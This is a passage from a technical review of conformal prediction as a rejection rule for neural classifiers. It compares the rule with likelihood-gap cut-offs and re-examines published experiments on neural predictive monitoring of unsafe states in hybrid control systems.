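With two classes, a calibration score above 0.5 means the true label had a likelihood below 0.5, so the network predicted the wrong class. If the network gets m of the n calibration examples wrong and there are no ties, then q is above 0.5 exactly when ε is below (m + 1)/(n + 1). For the machine's network, this threshold is 3/20, or 0.15, compared with an error rate of 2/19, or about 0.105. With thousands of calibration examples, the threshold and the error rate are almost the same.

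In *How Nonconformity Functions and Difficulty of Datasets Impact the Efficiency*, Aleksandrova and Chertov (2021) report the same switch in experiments. As ε grew, the share of one-label sets rose to a peak and then fell. They explain that when ε equals the network's error rate, the conformal classifier is allowed to make as many errors as the network does, so it can give one label every time. When ε is larger, it can only make the additional errors by giving empty sets.

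Lowering ε does not always make the rule more cautious. Suppose a network is wrong on 0.5 per cent of inputs and the user sets ε at 5 per cent. The rule then rejects inputs whose prediction sets are empty, and lowering ε to 1 per cent makes it accept more inputs. The rule becomes stricter only once ε is below about 0.5 per cent. Boman considers levels above the network's error rate to be of little practical interest and leaves them out of the benchmark. But for a network that is wrong once in 1,000 inputs, that leaves only levels below 0.1 per cent, where the rule rejects everything unless there are at least about 1,000 calibration examples.

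The equivalence also explains why the likelihood-based rule can accept far more inputs than the distance-based rule that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested. An input can be close to both classes or far from both, so with a distance score, some inputs get two-label sets and others get empty sets at the same ε. The two likelihoods sum to one, so they cannot both be high or both be low. At any given ε, the rejected inputs therefore all have two-label sets or all have empty sets, and the rule accepts almost everything near the ε where rejections switch from two-label sets to empty ones.

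### More than two classes

The equivalence extends to any number of classes if the score is changed to the margin score. A label's margin score is the highest likelihood among the other labels minus the label's own likelihood. It is −g for the predicted label, g for the runner-up, and at least g for every other label.

The argument is the same as before, except that q is the quantile of the margin scores. If q is zero or more, the set always includes the predicted label, and includes no other label exactly when g is above q. If q is negative, no other label can enter, and the set includes the predicted label exactly when g is at least −q. In both cases the set has one label when g is above |q|, and the cases differ only when g equals |q|. The likelihoods of labels ranked third or lower affect how many labels a rejected input gets, but not whether the rule rejects it.

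A margin score is positive exactly when the network has misclassified the example, so the switch again comes at (m + 1)/(n + 1). With the margin score, this holds for any number of classes.

For two classes, the margin score is 2*s* − 1, where *s* is one minus the likelihood. An *s* of 0.70 becomes 0.40 and an *s* of 0.20 becomes −0.60, which gives the cut-offs of 0.40 and 0.60 in the table. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (Huang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2005 book by Vovk and co-authors for the general result that two scores give the same prediction sets if they put all examples in the same order. The margin score and one minus the likelihood therefore give the same prediction sets when there are two classes.

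When the equivalence holds, the calibration set only determines the cut-off. A conformal rule can then catch more errors than a gap rule only if its cut-off is better, and the gap rule can use the same cut-off.

### One minus the likelihood with many classes

With three or more classes, conformal rejection using one minus the likelihood as its score is no longer equivalent to a threshold on the gap. A label enters the prediction set if its likelihood is at least t = 1 − q, so the set holds exactly one label when the top likelihood is at least t and the runner-up is below t. If t is 0.30, an input with likelihoods of 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22 gets one label and is accepted with a gap of 0.22. An input with likelihoods of 0.62, 0.36 and 0.02 gets two labels and is rejected, although its gap is larger, at 0.26.

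No cut-off on the gap or on the top likelihood can produce these two decisions. If the likelihoods are the true probabilities, the accepted prediction is also more likely to be wrong, with a 50 per cent chance of error compared with 38 per cent for the rejected one. The difference can be much larger with many classes. A top likelihood of 0.31 with 69 other labels at 0.01 each gives a one-label set, which is wrong 69 per cent of the time. Likelihoods of 0.69 and 0.31 give a two-label set, even though the top label is wrong only 31 per cent of the time.

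The rule produces these decisions because it excludes any label with a likelihood below 0.30. A label at 0.28 is just under that threshold, so it is excluded however weak its strongest rival is. This is reasonable for a user who wants a short list of candidates. For a controller that will act on a single answer, the chance that the answer is wrong matters more.

If t is above 0.5, two labels cannot both have a likelihood of t or more. The set then holds one label if the top likelihood is at least t and is empty otherwise, so conformal rejection rejects exactly the inputs whose top likelihood is below t.

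Melki, Diallo and colleagues (2024), in *The Penalized Inverse Probability Measure for Conformal Classification*, compare one minus the likelihood with the margin score on six made-up outputs that all give one label a likelihood of 0.10. The first score is 0.90 for that label every time, while its margin score ranges from 0.02, when the top label is barely ahead, to 0.60, when it is far ahead.

### Which score gives more one-label sets?

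In a 2017 study of neural networks on 21 datasets, Johansson and colleagues found that the margin score gave more one-label sets, while one minus the likelihood gave smaller sets on average. Aleksandrova and Chertov repeated the comparison with eight kinds of classifier on 11 real and five artificial datasets, and found the same trade-off in most cases. The exceptions included nearest-neighbour classifiers, for which the margin score was usually better on both measures.

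In their artificial data, the choice of score mattered much more on the hardest dataset than on the easiest. Each dataset had four overlapping clouds of 2,000 points, and the clouds were wider in the harder datasets. The classifiers' median error rate ranged from 0.1 per cent on the easiest dataset to 42.9 per cent on the hardest. The choice of score changed the share of one-label sets by at least two percentage points in none of the 40 combinations of classifier and ε on the easiest dataset, and in 37 of the 40 on the hardest.

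Aleksandrova and Chertov also measured the share of one-label sets that were correct, which is one minus the accepted error rate. This share barely depended on the score but varied widely with the data, from 100 per cent on the easiest artificial dataset to 77.5 per cent on the hardest. The accepted error rate on the hardest dataset therefore averaged 22.5 per cent, although the five values of ε averaged only about 10 per cent and the largest was 20 per cent.

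If two scores give equally accurate one-label sets, the score that gives more of them is the better rejection rule. This favours the margin score. But the accuracy figures are averages over all five values of ε, and averaging could hide a difference at the small values, which matter most for safety.

The same authors also proposed combining the two scores. The combination uses the set from one minus the likelihood if it contains exactly one label. Otherwise, it uses the margin score's set at ε/2 if that contains exactly one label, and keeps the first set if not. On the artificial data, the combination was never worse than one minus the likelihood alone. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because the combined set can miss the true label only if one of the two original sets does, which limits the miss rate to 1.5ε rather than ε. In the artificial tests, the average miss rate exceeded ε by at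 most one percentage point.

Melki and colleagues found the usual trade-off between getting many one-label sets and keeping sets small on average. They used about 14,800 images of 13 plant classes, for a robot that sprays weeds, aimed for 90 per cent coverage, and repeated the calibration and testing on 1,000 random splits. With the margin score, just over half of the sets had one label, more than with any other score. But its sets were also the largest on average, and their size varied far more from split to split. That variation would worry a user who wants short lists, but most of it may come from rejected inputs, whose sets can grow from a few labels to all 13 without changing any decision.

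When the only aim is to minimize the share of sets with more than one label at a given coverage, *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2026) proves that the best score leads to a rule that gives the top label alone if its likelihood reaches a cut-off, and every label otherwise. As a rejection rule, this is Chow's rule with a network's likelihoods in place of the true probabilities.

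A set containing every label always includes the correct one. If a method is judged only by its share of one-label sets, then once it gives an input more than one label, adding all the others doesn't worsen its score and removes any risk of a miss. All the misses that the coverage target allows can then fall on one-label sets. Wang and colleagues consider such enormous sets impractical, so their own method balances the share of one-label sets against the average set size. The table shows the share of sets with more than one label at 95 per cent coverage. Empty sets were extremely rare, so this is effectively the rejection rate.

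| Rule | ImageNet, ResNet152 | ImageNet, ViT-h-14 | TissueMNIST | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the likelihood | 46.6% | 22.4% | 78.8% | 67.5% |
| Balanced score of Wang and colleagues | 37.0% | 17.5% | 63.8% | 58.7% |
| Cut-off on the top likelihood | 24.9% | 13.5% | 56.2% | 54.4% |

ResNet152 and ViT-h-14 are image networks. TissueMNIST contains microscope images of kidney cells in eight classes. MMLU contains exam questions with four possible answers each, and a small language model answered them.

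On ImageNet with ResNet152, the cut-off on the top likelihood rejects about half as many inputs as one minus the likelihood does at equal coverage. This does not make it the safer rule, and equal coverage is the wrong thing to hold fixed when comparing rejection rules. All of the cut-off's misses are one-label sets, so about 5 per cent of all inputs are accepted errors, or 6.7 per cent of the accepted ones. With one minus the likelihood, some of the misses may fall on rejected sets with several labels. Its accepted error rate could therefore be as high as 9.4 per cent or well below 6.7 per cent, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

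### Separate calibration for each class

With class-conditional calibration, the two methods can reject different inputs even when there are only two classes, because each label has its own quantile and therefore its own likelihood threshold. Suppose the network gives many truly unsafe states a low likelihood of being unsafe. To keep "unsafe" in the prediction sets of 99 per cent of truly unsafe states, the procedure has to include that label whenever its likelihood is at least, say, 0.05. If the network gives truly safe states a high likelihood of being safe, the threshold for "safe" might be 0.90.

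A state with likelihoods of 0.97 for "safe" and 0.03 for "unsafe" gets only the label "safe". A state with 0.92 and 0.08 gets both labels, so the rule rejects it. A state with 0.85 and 0.15 gets only the label "unsafe", although the network predicts "safe" with a likelihood gap of 0.70.

In the last case, a program that follows the rule "accept the network's prediction if the set holds one label" would wrongly accept "safe", which the calibration has excluded. The user can avoid this by rejecting the state when the single label differs from the prediction, or by acting on the label in the set instead. Either choice is defensible for a controller, because a needless stop is about as bad as a rejection.

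Apart from such overrides, the class-conditional rule amounts to a separate minimum gap for each predicted class. In this example, it accepts a prediction of "safe" only when the gap is above 0.90, and it accepts every prediction of "unsafe". Fumera and colleagues' separate thresholds have the same form. Someone using the likelihood gap can therefore get most of the benefit by setting two cut-offs, one for each class.

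Calibrating each class separately can put a rare class in far more prediction sets than its share of the images would suggest. Boman cut ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, to a tenth of their usual size, so that each made up about 0.1 per cent of the images. At ε = 0.10, each rare class appeared in 7 to 28 per cent of all prediction sets, depending on the score. Each rare class probably had only about ten calibration images. With ten, the quantile at ε = 0.10 is the highest score, so one badly misjudged image determines how often the label appears. In the easier CIFAR-10, where only one of the ten classes was rare, that class made up 1.08 per cent of the images and appeared in 1.2 to 1.6 per cent of the sets.

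### Raw scores, features and energy

A nonconformity score does not have to use the likelihoods. Boman compared scores based on a network's likelihoods, on its raw scores before softmax, and on its features, which are the numbers the network computes just before the raw scores. Boman measured the average number of labels per set over a range of ε from 0.001 up to the network's error rate, and took the median over 100 random splits. The table gives some of the results for one network, ResNet-50, where lower numbers are better.

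| Score | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between likelihoods | 166.2 | 16.3 | 1.40 |
| Margin between raw scores | 8.8 | 5.9 | 1.15 |
| Angle between the features and the class average | 18.6 | 2.8 | 1.28 |
| Estimated change in features needed to produce the label | 7.6 | 4.2 | 1.12 |

The second row is much better than the first, although both use the same likelihoods. Under softmax, the margin between two raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods, so the conformal rule accepts an input when the top likelihood is at least a certain multiple of the runner-up. This ratio can rank inputs differently from the gap. In the earlier three-class example, the input with likelihoods of 0.50 and 0.28 has the higher ratio (1.79 against 1.72), but the input with 0.62 and 0.36 has the larger gap (0.26 against 0.22). With two classes and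 a gap of g, the ratio is (1 + g)/(1 − g), which always rises with g, so both methods rank inputs the same way and the conformal rule has no advantage.

Much of the difference in average set size probably has nothing to do with rejection either. Suppose the quantile of the likelihood margins is 0.90. Any input whose top likelihood is 0.90 or less then gets all 1,000 labels, because no label's likelihood can be more than 0.90 below the top one. A few such inputs raise the average greatly. But a controller rejects an input with two labels just as it rejects one with 1,000, so the average set size is a poor guide to how many inputs it would reject or which ones.

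Features can contain information that the gap lacks. ResNet-50 reduces 2,048 features to one raw score per class, so two images can have identical likelihoods and very different features. An image far from every class average can get an empty set even if its gap is large. In Boman's tests, scores based on the distance to a class average gave the smallest sets for nearly every network and dataset, though the best space for measuring that distance (features, raw scores or likelihoods) varied. All the tests used data from the same source as the calibration set.

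Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores. Adding 10 to every raw score leaves all the likelihoods, and therefore the gap, unchanged. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantity called the free energy to recover this level. The negative free energy is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each raw score. It is almost equal to the highest raw score when that score is far above the rest.

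One example is a pair of CIFAR-100 images with top likelihoods of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified the first correctly but ranked the second's true label 27th. The second image has a gap of at least 0.996, so a gap rule would have to reject nearly everything else to catch the mistake. The images' negative free energies, 32.5 and 14.1, are easy to tell apart. This pair was hand-picked, but the energies also shifted steadily across the whole test set as the true label ranked lower.

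Akhavan Attar and colleagues multiply an existing nonconformity score by a factor that grows with the negative free energy. They prove that this is equivalent to keeping the original score and giving each input its own cut-off. The cut-off is looser for unfamiliar inputs, so their prediction sets include more labels. Two inputs with identical likelihoods can therefore get different decisions, which is impossible under any rule based on the gap.

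The benefit depended on ε. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.01, the average set for one of the scores shrank from 29.8 labels to 22.9, and from 50.3 to 35.2 when the network had trained on unbalanced classes. At ε = 0.10 with balanced training, the average stayed at 2.87 labels. Sets should be larger for images from an unrelated collection, indicating doubt. For one score the average rose from 6.2 labels to 86.8 out of 100, but for two others it rose only from about 3.7 to 5.5. These are again averages, so they don't show how many of the unrelated images still got one label.

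### Random tie-breaking and rounded likelihoods

The equivalence also assumes that the p-values are computed without randomness. When a user multiplies the number of ties by a random fraction, two states with the same gap can get different decisions. If no calibration score equals the new one, the fraction changes a p-value by at most 1/(n + 1), so it changes decisions only for states very close to the cut-off.

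Rounding can make the effect larger. Computers often store likelihoods in a format that rounds the top likelihood to exactly 1 when its raw score is about 17 or more above the other. All such inputs have a gap of 1 and a nonconformity score of 0, so neither method can rank them. Suppose 960 of 1,000 calibration scores are 0 and ε is 0.05. Without random tie-breaking, q is 0 and the rule accepts every input with a gap of 1, whereas with random tie-breaking it rejects about 1 per cent of those inputs at random. With two classes, the user can avoid this by calculating the score from the difference between the raw scores, which still ranks these inputs.

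Some scores use randomness more heavily. Adaptive prediction sets, a popular method from 2020, adds up the likelihoods from the highest down to the label being scored, and counts only a random fraction of the last one. Boman points out that calibrated sets do not need this random term for their coverage guarantee. Replacing it with a small constant reduced the average set size on CIFAR-100 from 18.2 labels to 6.7.

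Huang and colleagues removed the likelihoods from this method and kept only the rank of each label. With one ImageNet network, the average set shrank from 88.2 labels to 6.3. But they also prove that the size of each set then depends only on the random number, not on the input. Suppose the true label is the network's first choice for 90 per cent of inputs and among its first two for 97 per cent. At ε = 0.05, every input gets two labels with a probability of 5/7 and one label otherwise. Rejecting the inputs with two labels would remove 71 per cent of inputs at random, and the error rate on the accepted inputs would still be 10 per cent, the same as with no rejection. Huang and colleagues recognized that such sets cannot adapt to difficult inputs, and put the top likelihood back into the score they recommend.

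## What did the experiments on predicting unsafe states find?

A hybrid system moves continuously but also switches between discrete modes. In a car under cruise control, for example, the speed changes smoothly, while the controller switches between accelerating, two levels of braking, and fine adjustment near the set speed. A model checker is a program that uses a hybrid system's equations to determine whether the system can reach an unsafe state. In neural state classification, which Phan and colleagues introduced in 2018, a neural network learns to imitate a model checker. The user samples thousands of states, labels each one with the model checker, and trains the network on these examples. A state is labeled "unsafe" if the system can reach an unsafe state from it within a time limit, and "safe" otherwise.

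The network is used because it is faster than a model checker. *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model checker took about 1.5 minutes to label 100 states of a cruise controller, and about four minutes for 100 states of three connected water tanks. The networks needed at most 31 milliseconds per state, including the decision whether to reject. When the model checker could not decide, the researchers labelled the state "unsafe".

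Bortolussi and colleagues report that the networks of Phan and colleagues classified 99.25 to 99.98 per cent of states correctly across six systems. Engineers want such a network as the monitor in designs where an ordinary controller runs the machine until the monitor predicts trouble, and a simpler controller with a safety certificate then takes over. A false positive is a safe state that the network labels "unsafe", and a false negative is an unsafe state that it labels "safe". False negatives are the dangerous errors, because the backup controller then does not take over.

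Phan and colleagues reduced false negatives by lowering the network's likelihood threshold for answering "unsafe". For a controller that treats every refusal as "unsafe", this has the same effect as rejecting the most doubtful "safe" answers. They also searched for false negatives and retrained the network on them, which cut the highest false-negative rate among the six systems from 0.33 to 0.15 per cent.

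### The 2019 test on three systems

Bortolussi and colleagues added conformal rejection to networks for three systems: a cruise controller, a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, and a model of a nerve cell's electrical spikes. A state counted as "unsafe" if the car could fall at least 1 metre per second below its set speed, the pendulum could tilt more than 45 degrees, or the cell's voltage could drop below its resting range. For each system, they used 14,000 states for training, 6,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. The networks were tiny, with three hidden layers of ten neurons and a single output, the likelihood of "unsafe". The likelihood of "safe" was one minus that output.

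The nonconformity score was one minus the likelihood of the label. The calibration set pooled both classes, and the p-values used random tie-breaking. To choose ε, the researchers plotted the confidence and credibility of the test states and drew a line between the high-confidence and low-confidence states, ignoring which predictions were right.

| System | ε | Rejection rate | Errors by the network | Errors rejected |
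|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell | 0.000175 | 4.78% | 31 | 31 |
| Pendulum | 0.000167 | 0.84% | 7 | 7 |
| Cruise controller | 0.000170 | 0.55% | 6 | 5 |

Together, the three rules rejected 43 of 44 errors. They rejected about 617 of the 30,000 test states, or 2.1 per cent, so they also rejected about 13 correct predictions for every error. The published counts combine false positives and false negatives, so it is unclear whether the one missed error was dangerous.

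The paper also claims that conformal rejection is experimentally superior to the likelihood gap, a "naive" measure of uncertainty equal to the absolute difference between the two class likelihoods. Bortolussi and colleagues plotted the gap for every test state, marked the errors, and judged that the gap did not separate them well enough from the correct predictions, especially for the nerve cell. But they did not choose a cut-off for the gap or report a rejection rate or the number of errors caught, so there is no figure for the gap to compare with 43 out of 44.

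### The conformal rule as a gap cut-off

This set-up meets the conditions under which conformal rejection is equivalent to requiring a minimum likelihood gap, apart from random tie-breaking. The published values of ε let us calculate that minimum.

With 6,000 calibration examples, p-values rise in steps of 1/6,001, or about 0.0001666. All three values of ε are just above one step. Consider a state that the network labels "safe". The rule accepts it if the p-value of "unsafe" is at most ε, and there are three cases:

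- If the score for "unsafe" is higher than all the calibration scores, its p-value is at most 1/6,001, and the rule accepts.
- If two or more calibration scores are higher, the p-value is at least 2/6,001, and the rule rejects.
- If exactly one calibration score is higher, the p-value falls at random between 1/6,001 and 2/6,001. The rule then accepts with a probability of about 5 per cent for the nerve cell, 2 per cent for the cruise controller and 0.2 per cent for the pendulum.

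Credibility must also be above ε, but this condition hardly ever matters. It would fail only if at most one of the 6,000 calibration examples fitted its true label worse than the new state fits "safe".

The highest calibration score comes from the network's most confident mistake on the calibration set, so, with rare exceptions, the rule accepts a prediction only if the network is more confident in it than it was in that mistake. If the network had labeled an unsafe calibration state "safe" with a likelihood of 0.98, the rule would accept only predictions with a top likelihood above 0.98, which means a gap above 0.96.

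A user of the likelihood gap could have set the same cut-off by finding the largest gap among the network's calibration mistakes. This gap rule would have rejected every state that the conformal rule rejected, including the 43 errors, as well as the few states that the conformal rule accepted by chance through tie-breaking. Even if tie-breaking could have affected all 478 rejected nerve-cell states, it would have let only about 25 more through. For the other two systems, the expected number is about one. The gap rule's overall rejection rate would still have been about 2.1 per cent.

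Rounding doesn't explain the reported advantage either. If the network had made a calibration mistake with a likelihood that the computer rounded to exactly 1, no prediction could have been more confident than that mistake, and the rule would have rejected roughly half the test states or more.

So the conformal rule did not rank the states better than the gap did. The two plots probably look different because of their scales. Bortolussi and colleagues note that the confidence values all lie in an extremely narrow range near 100 per cent, so differences between them are visible only on a magnified scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error with a gap of 0.96 and a correct prediction with a gap of 0.999 look almost the same, but a cut-off of 0.97 still separates them.

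The researchers may also have had a looser cut-off in mind for the gap, or have thought a strict one would reject too many correct predictions. The published results don't show whether either is true, because they include no cut-off or rejection rate for the gap. The plot of confidence does have the practical advantage that a suitable cut-off is easy to find by eye, because most states lie in a band at the top whose lower edge is one minus 1/6,001.

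The cut-off is fragile because it depends on a single example, the most confident calibration mistake. Without that example, the cut-off would drop to the gap of the second most confident mistake. For any network that makes at least a few mistakes, a rule with these values of ε misses about 1.7 errors per 10,000 states on average, regardless of the network's accuracy. That is about five missed errors across the three systems, so missing only one was better than average, though the sample contained few errors. For the pendulum network, which made seven errors, the rule would catch only about five on average.

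The paper has some small inconsistencies. A figure shows four errors for the cruise controller, while the table of results lists six. The paper reports an estimated accuracy of 99.83 per cent for accepted pendulum predictions, but its formula gives 99.98 per cent.

### Learning where to put the cut-off

Later in 2019, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, in *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, replaced the line drawn by eye with a learned one. For each calibration example, they computed confidence and credibility from the other examples' scores and recorded whether the network had misclassified it. They then used support vector machines, a standard method for fitting a boundary between two groups of points, to separate the errors from the correct predictions.

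Errors are so rare that a boundary that missed them all would still be right almost every time, so the researchers gave errors a larger weight. With 6,000 calibration examples and 20 errors, for instance, accepting an error counts about 300 times as much as rejecting a correct prediction. This helps explain why the learned rules reject many more states than the networks get wrong. The cruise controller's rule rejected 3.46 per cent of states and caught every error, while the earlier rule had rejected 0.55 per cent and missed one. The networks were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

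The algorithm learned one pair of thresholds for false negatives and another for false positives. But the final rule applied the stricter threshold of each kind to every state, whatever the network's answer. This wastes some information, since a wrong "safe" answer is always a false negative and a wrong "unsafe" answer is always a false positive. Applying each pair only to the matching answer would reject fewer states, though it might also let a few more errors through.

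The 2021 journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues uses a single curved boundary for both kinds of error. Apart from tie-breaking, the gap determines both confidence and credibility, so on a plot of the two, all states lie along a single curve from small gaps to large ones. A boundary of any shape can only divide this curve at certain gap values. The support vector machine therefore chooses gap cut-offs automatically, and a user could run it on the gap directly.

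Neither paper tests that option. Bortolussi and colleagues cite the plots from the first 2019 paper as evidence that the gap detects errors poorly, because the network is overconfident when it is wrong. But a gap rule can still work with an overconfident network if the network is even more confident when it is right.

Bortolussi and colleagues describe a drawback of credibility. An accurate network gives most calibration examples a score very close to zero, so tiny differences in likelihood cause large differences in credibility. Suppose 5,000 of the 6,000 calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.001, and the other 1,000 are higher. A state with a score of 0.0001 for its predicted label has a credibility of about 0.92, and one with a score of 0.0009 has a credibility of about 0.25. Their likelihood gaps are nearly equal, at 0.9998 and 0.9982. When the researchers retrained the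 same network on the same data, the areas of low credibility moved, except near the actual errors. They blame this instability for needlessly high rejection rates.

### Fewer errors, but not fewer missed ones

In both papers, the researchers use the rejected states to improve the network, a technique called active learning. They draw a large pool of random states, apply the rejection rule, and have the model checker label only the rejected ones. They add some of these to the training set and some to the calibration set, then train a new network and a new rejection rule. To make credibility more stable, they first add a batch of rejected states only to the calibration set, then use the updated rule to pick the states for retraining.

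Bortolussi and colleagues compared this with adding the same number of randomly chosen states. They used five systems: the nerve cell, the cruise controller, the water tanks, a helicopter controller with 29 variables, and an artificial pancreas that must avoid dangerously low blood sugar. The table adds up the results for all five, with 10,000 test states each, and averages them over five training runs.

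| | Initial network | After adding random states | After active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rejection rate | 6.2% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| False positives | 120.8 | 87.6 | 25.0 |
| False positives missed by the rule | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| False negatives | 87.6 | 73.2 | 24.4 |
| False negatives missed by the rule | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Active learning removed about three quarters of the network's errors and four fifths of the rejections. But the number of false negatives that the method missed rose from 0.2 to 1.4 per run, or from one to seven over the five runs. The paper's introduction gives the figures after active learning, when the method missed only 1.4 of 49.4 errors. All of the missed errors were false negatives, the dangerous kind.

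The numbers are small, and 1.2 of the 1.4 come from the helicopter. A looser rule that rejects a fifth as many states could be worth one more missed error per 50,000. A user who disagrees can increase the weight on false negatives, which the researchers left at its neutral setting. Still, a more accurate network did not make the accepted predictions safer. Active learning mostly removes errors that the rule was already rejecting.

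The helicopter results in the 2021 version are similar. In the one run that Bortolussi and colleagues report in detail, active learning cut the network's errors from 79 to 51 and the rejection rate from 6.75 to 4.52 per cent, but the rule missed about three errors both before and after.

Active learning breaks the conformal guarantee. The guarantee requires the calibration states to be exchangeable with the states that the machine will encounter, and active learning adds extra difficult states to the calibration set. In both papers, the researchers argue that the guarantee still holds because they select the new training and calibration states in the same way. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, acknowledge that it is lost. In their tests at ε = 0.05, coverage nevertheless rose from about 95 per cent to between 96.6 and almost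 100 per cent. This makes sense, because difficult calibration states have high scores, which raise the threshold for leaving a label out.

### Comparison with Bayesian networks

The 2021 journal version adds the pendulum as a sixth system and compares conformal rejection with a Bayesian method. This method uses a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. The researchers drew 100 sets of weights, computed the network's answer with each, and used the mean and variance of the answers to measure uncertainty. Another statistical model, a Gaussian process, then learned which combinations of mean and variance to reject. The distribution over the weights is too complicated to compute exactly, so the researchers tried two approximations, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

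The table shows the share of errors caught and the rejection rate for each method before active learning, averaged over five runs.

| System | Conformal: caught | Conformal: rejected | Variational: caught | Variational: rejected | Monte Carlo: caught | Monte Carlo: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% | 5.4% | 83.8% | 1.5% | 96.7% | 9.7% |
| Pancreas | 100% | 5.0% | 97.2% | 5.4% | 96.7% | 9.3% |
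| Cruise controller | 100% | 3.6% | 91.2% | 3.7% | 98.0% | 7.8% |
| Water tanks | 100% | 4.4% | 74.9% | 1.1% | 93.3% | 6.6% |
| Helicopter | 97.2% | 6.1% | 84.2% | 13.6% | 91.6% | 16.0% |
| Nerve cell | 100% | 4.0% | 85.8% | 6.0% | 99.2% | 21.8% |

The conformal rule caught every error in five of the six systems, where the networks made between 12 and 45 errors each. In the helicopter tests it missed between one and two of 57 errors on average.

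Monte Carlo did worse than the conformal rule in every system, rejecting more states and catching a smaller share of the errors. The comparison with variational inference is less clear. For the pendulum and the water tanks, the variational rule rejected only about a quarter as many states as the conformal rule, and it might have caught as many errors if it had rejected as many states. For the pancreas and the cruise controller, the rejection rates were nearly equal, and the conformal rule caught a larger share of the errors.

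But the methods also used different networks. For the cruise controller, the ordinary network made 12 errors and the variational one made 75, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the rejection rule. Testing a gap cut-off on an ordinary network would have better shown whether conformal prediction was responsible for the good results.

Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian method did worse because it involves several successive approximations. It was also sensitive to its settings. When they retrained the water-tank network on additional random states without adjusting the Monte Carlo settings, the share of errors caught fell from 96.8 to 52.6 per cent, and the rejection rate rose from 5.0 to 11.3 per cent. After they adjusted the settings, the method caught 96.5 per cent of errors and rejected 3.6 per cent of states.

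All these results use pooled calibration for the "safe" and "unsafe" labels. The researchers used class-conditional calibration only in an extra experiment, where they applied conformal prediction to the rejection rule itself. The classes were "error" and "correct prediction", and the new rule rejected a state only if its prediction set contained "error" alone. For the helicopter and the pancreas, the new rule had a lower rejection rate than the initial rule and caught at least as many errors, at ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.057. The researchers found these values by comparing results across a range of ε, so the benefit may be smaller on new data.

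### Noisy and incomplete measurements

The earlier experiments give the monitor the machine's exact state, but in practice it has only noisy, incomplete sensor readings. Cairoli and colleagues tested two ways to deal with this. The end-to-end version predicts "safe" or "unsafe" directly from a short series of readings. The two-step version estimates the full state with one network, then classifies it with another.

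The task was much harder for some systems. The pendulum's monitor received only a noisy measure of the pendulum's energy, and the end-to-end version had to reject 27 per cent of inputs to catch 93 per cent of its errors. The two-step version rejected 10 per cent of inputs and caught 91 per cent of its errors. On average across all six systems, the end-to-end version rejected about 11 per cent of inputs and the two-step version about 9 per cent.

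For two of the systems tested, the two-step version missed a larger share of false negatives, the dangerous errors, than of false positives. For the pendulum, it missed 10 of 91 false negatives and 3 of 66 false positives. For the water tanks, it missed 4 of 56 false negatives and none of 51 false positives. It caught all errors of both kinds for the helicopter, a pair of linked oscillators and a model of enzyme activity. Cairoli and colleagues trained a single rule for both kinds of error, although they regard false negatives as the most problematic. A stricter cut-off for "safe" answers would have been an obvious thing to try.

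These networks may be an exception to the equivalence between conformal rejection and the likelihood gap. Their last layer produces two non-negative outputs that do not have to sum to one, so both can be low at once. The conformal p-values could then contain information that the gap between the two outputs does not. The study does not include a rule based on the gap, so it is unknown whether this information helps to catch errors.

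The researchers also tested series of readings that overlapped in time, as they would in a running machine. Such readings are not exchangeable, because each one resembles the last, but coverage stayed between 93.4 and 95.9 per cent at ε = 0.05. Error detection declined more. For the nerve cell, the two-step network was right only 90.4 per cent of the time, and the rule caught 82 per cent of its errors while rejecting 26.6 per cent of inputs. About 2.4 per cent of the accepted predictions were therefore wrong, even though coverage was almost exactly the intended 95 per cent.

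In another test, they raised the variance of the water tanks' sensor noise from 0.01 to 0.25 after training. The network became less accurate and the rule caught a smaller share of its errors, but it also rejected more inputs. They suggest watching for a rise in the rejection rate as a warning that something has changed.

### From labels to safety margins

*Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) is a tutorial that brings these methods together. It also covers systems that behave randomly, and monitors that predict how well a machine will meet a safety requirement instead of giving a yes or no. It still uses conformal measures of uncertainty to identify predictions that the user should reject.

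When a system behaves randomly, the same state can lead to a safe or an unsafe outcome, so a single "safe" or "unsafe" label is inadequate. Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity*, therefore predict an interval for the safety margin. For a drone that must avoid buildings, the margin is positive if the flight stays clear of them and negative if it does not, and its size is the disturbance needed to change the outcome. If the whole interval is above zero, the drone will probably be safe. If it includes zero, the outcome is uncertain, and a controller can treat this like a rejection.

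The earlier monitors were calibrated on safe and unsafe states together. Because failures are rare, Cairoli and colleagues add a separate coverage guarantee for each outcome, as class-conditional calibration does for each class. They also give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current state, which provides an approximate guarantee for each neighbourhood of similar states.

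## Which method holds up when the data change after calibration?

Drift removes the conformal guarantee because it breaks exchangeability. Suppose the car's brakes wear out after calibration. Some states that used to be safe are now unsafe, but the network still gives them a high likelihood of "safe". The true label, "unsafe", then gets a higher score than nearly all the calibration scores, so the procedure drops it from the set.

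Even a little drift can push the miss rate well above a strict limit. If a share d of inputs are of a new kind and the rest come from the same source as the calibration data, a miss rate guaranteed to be at most ε can reach (1 − d)ε + d. With ε = 0.01 and 3 per cent of inputs of the new kind, that is almost 4 per cent. The binomial bound for a likelihood-gap cut-off fails in the same way.

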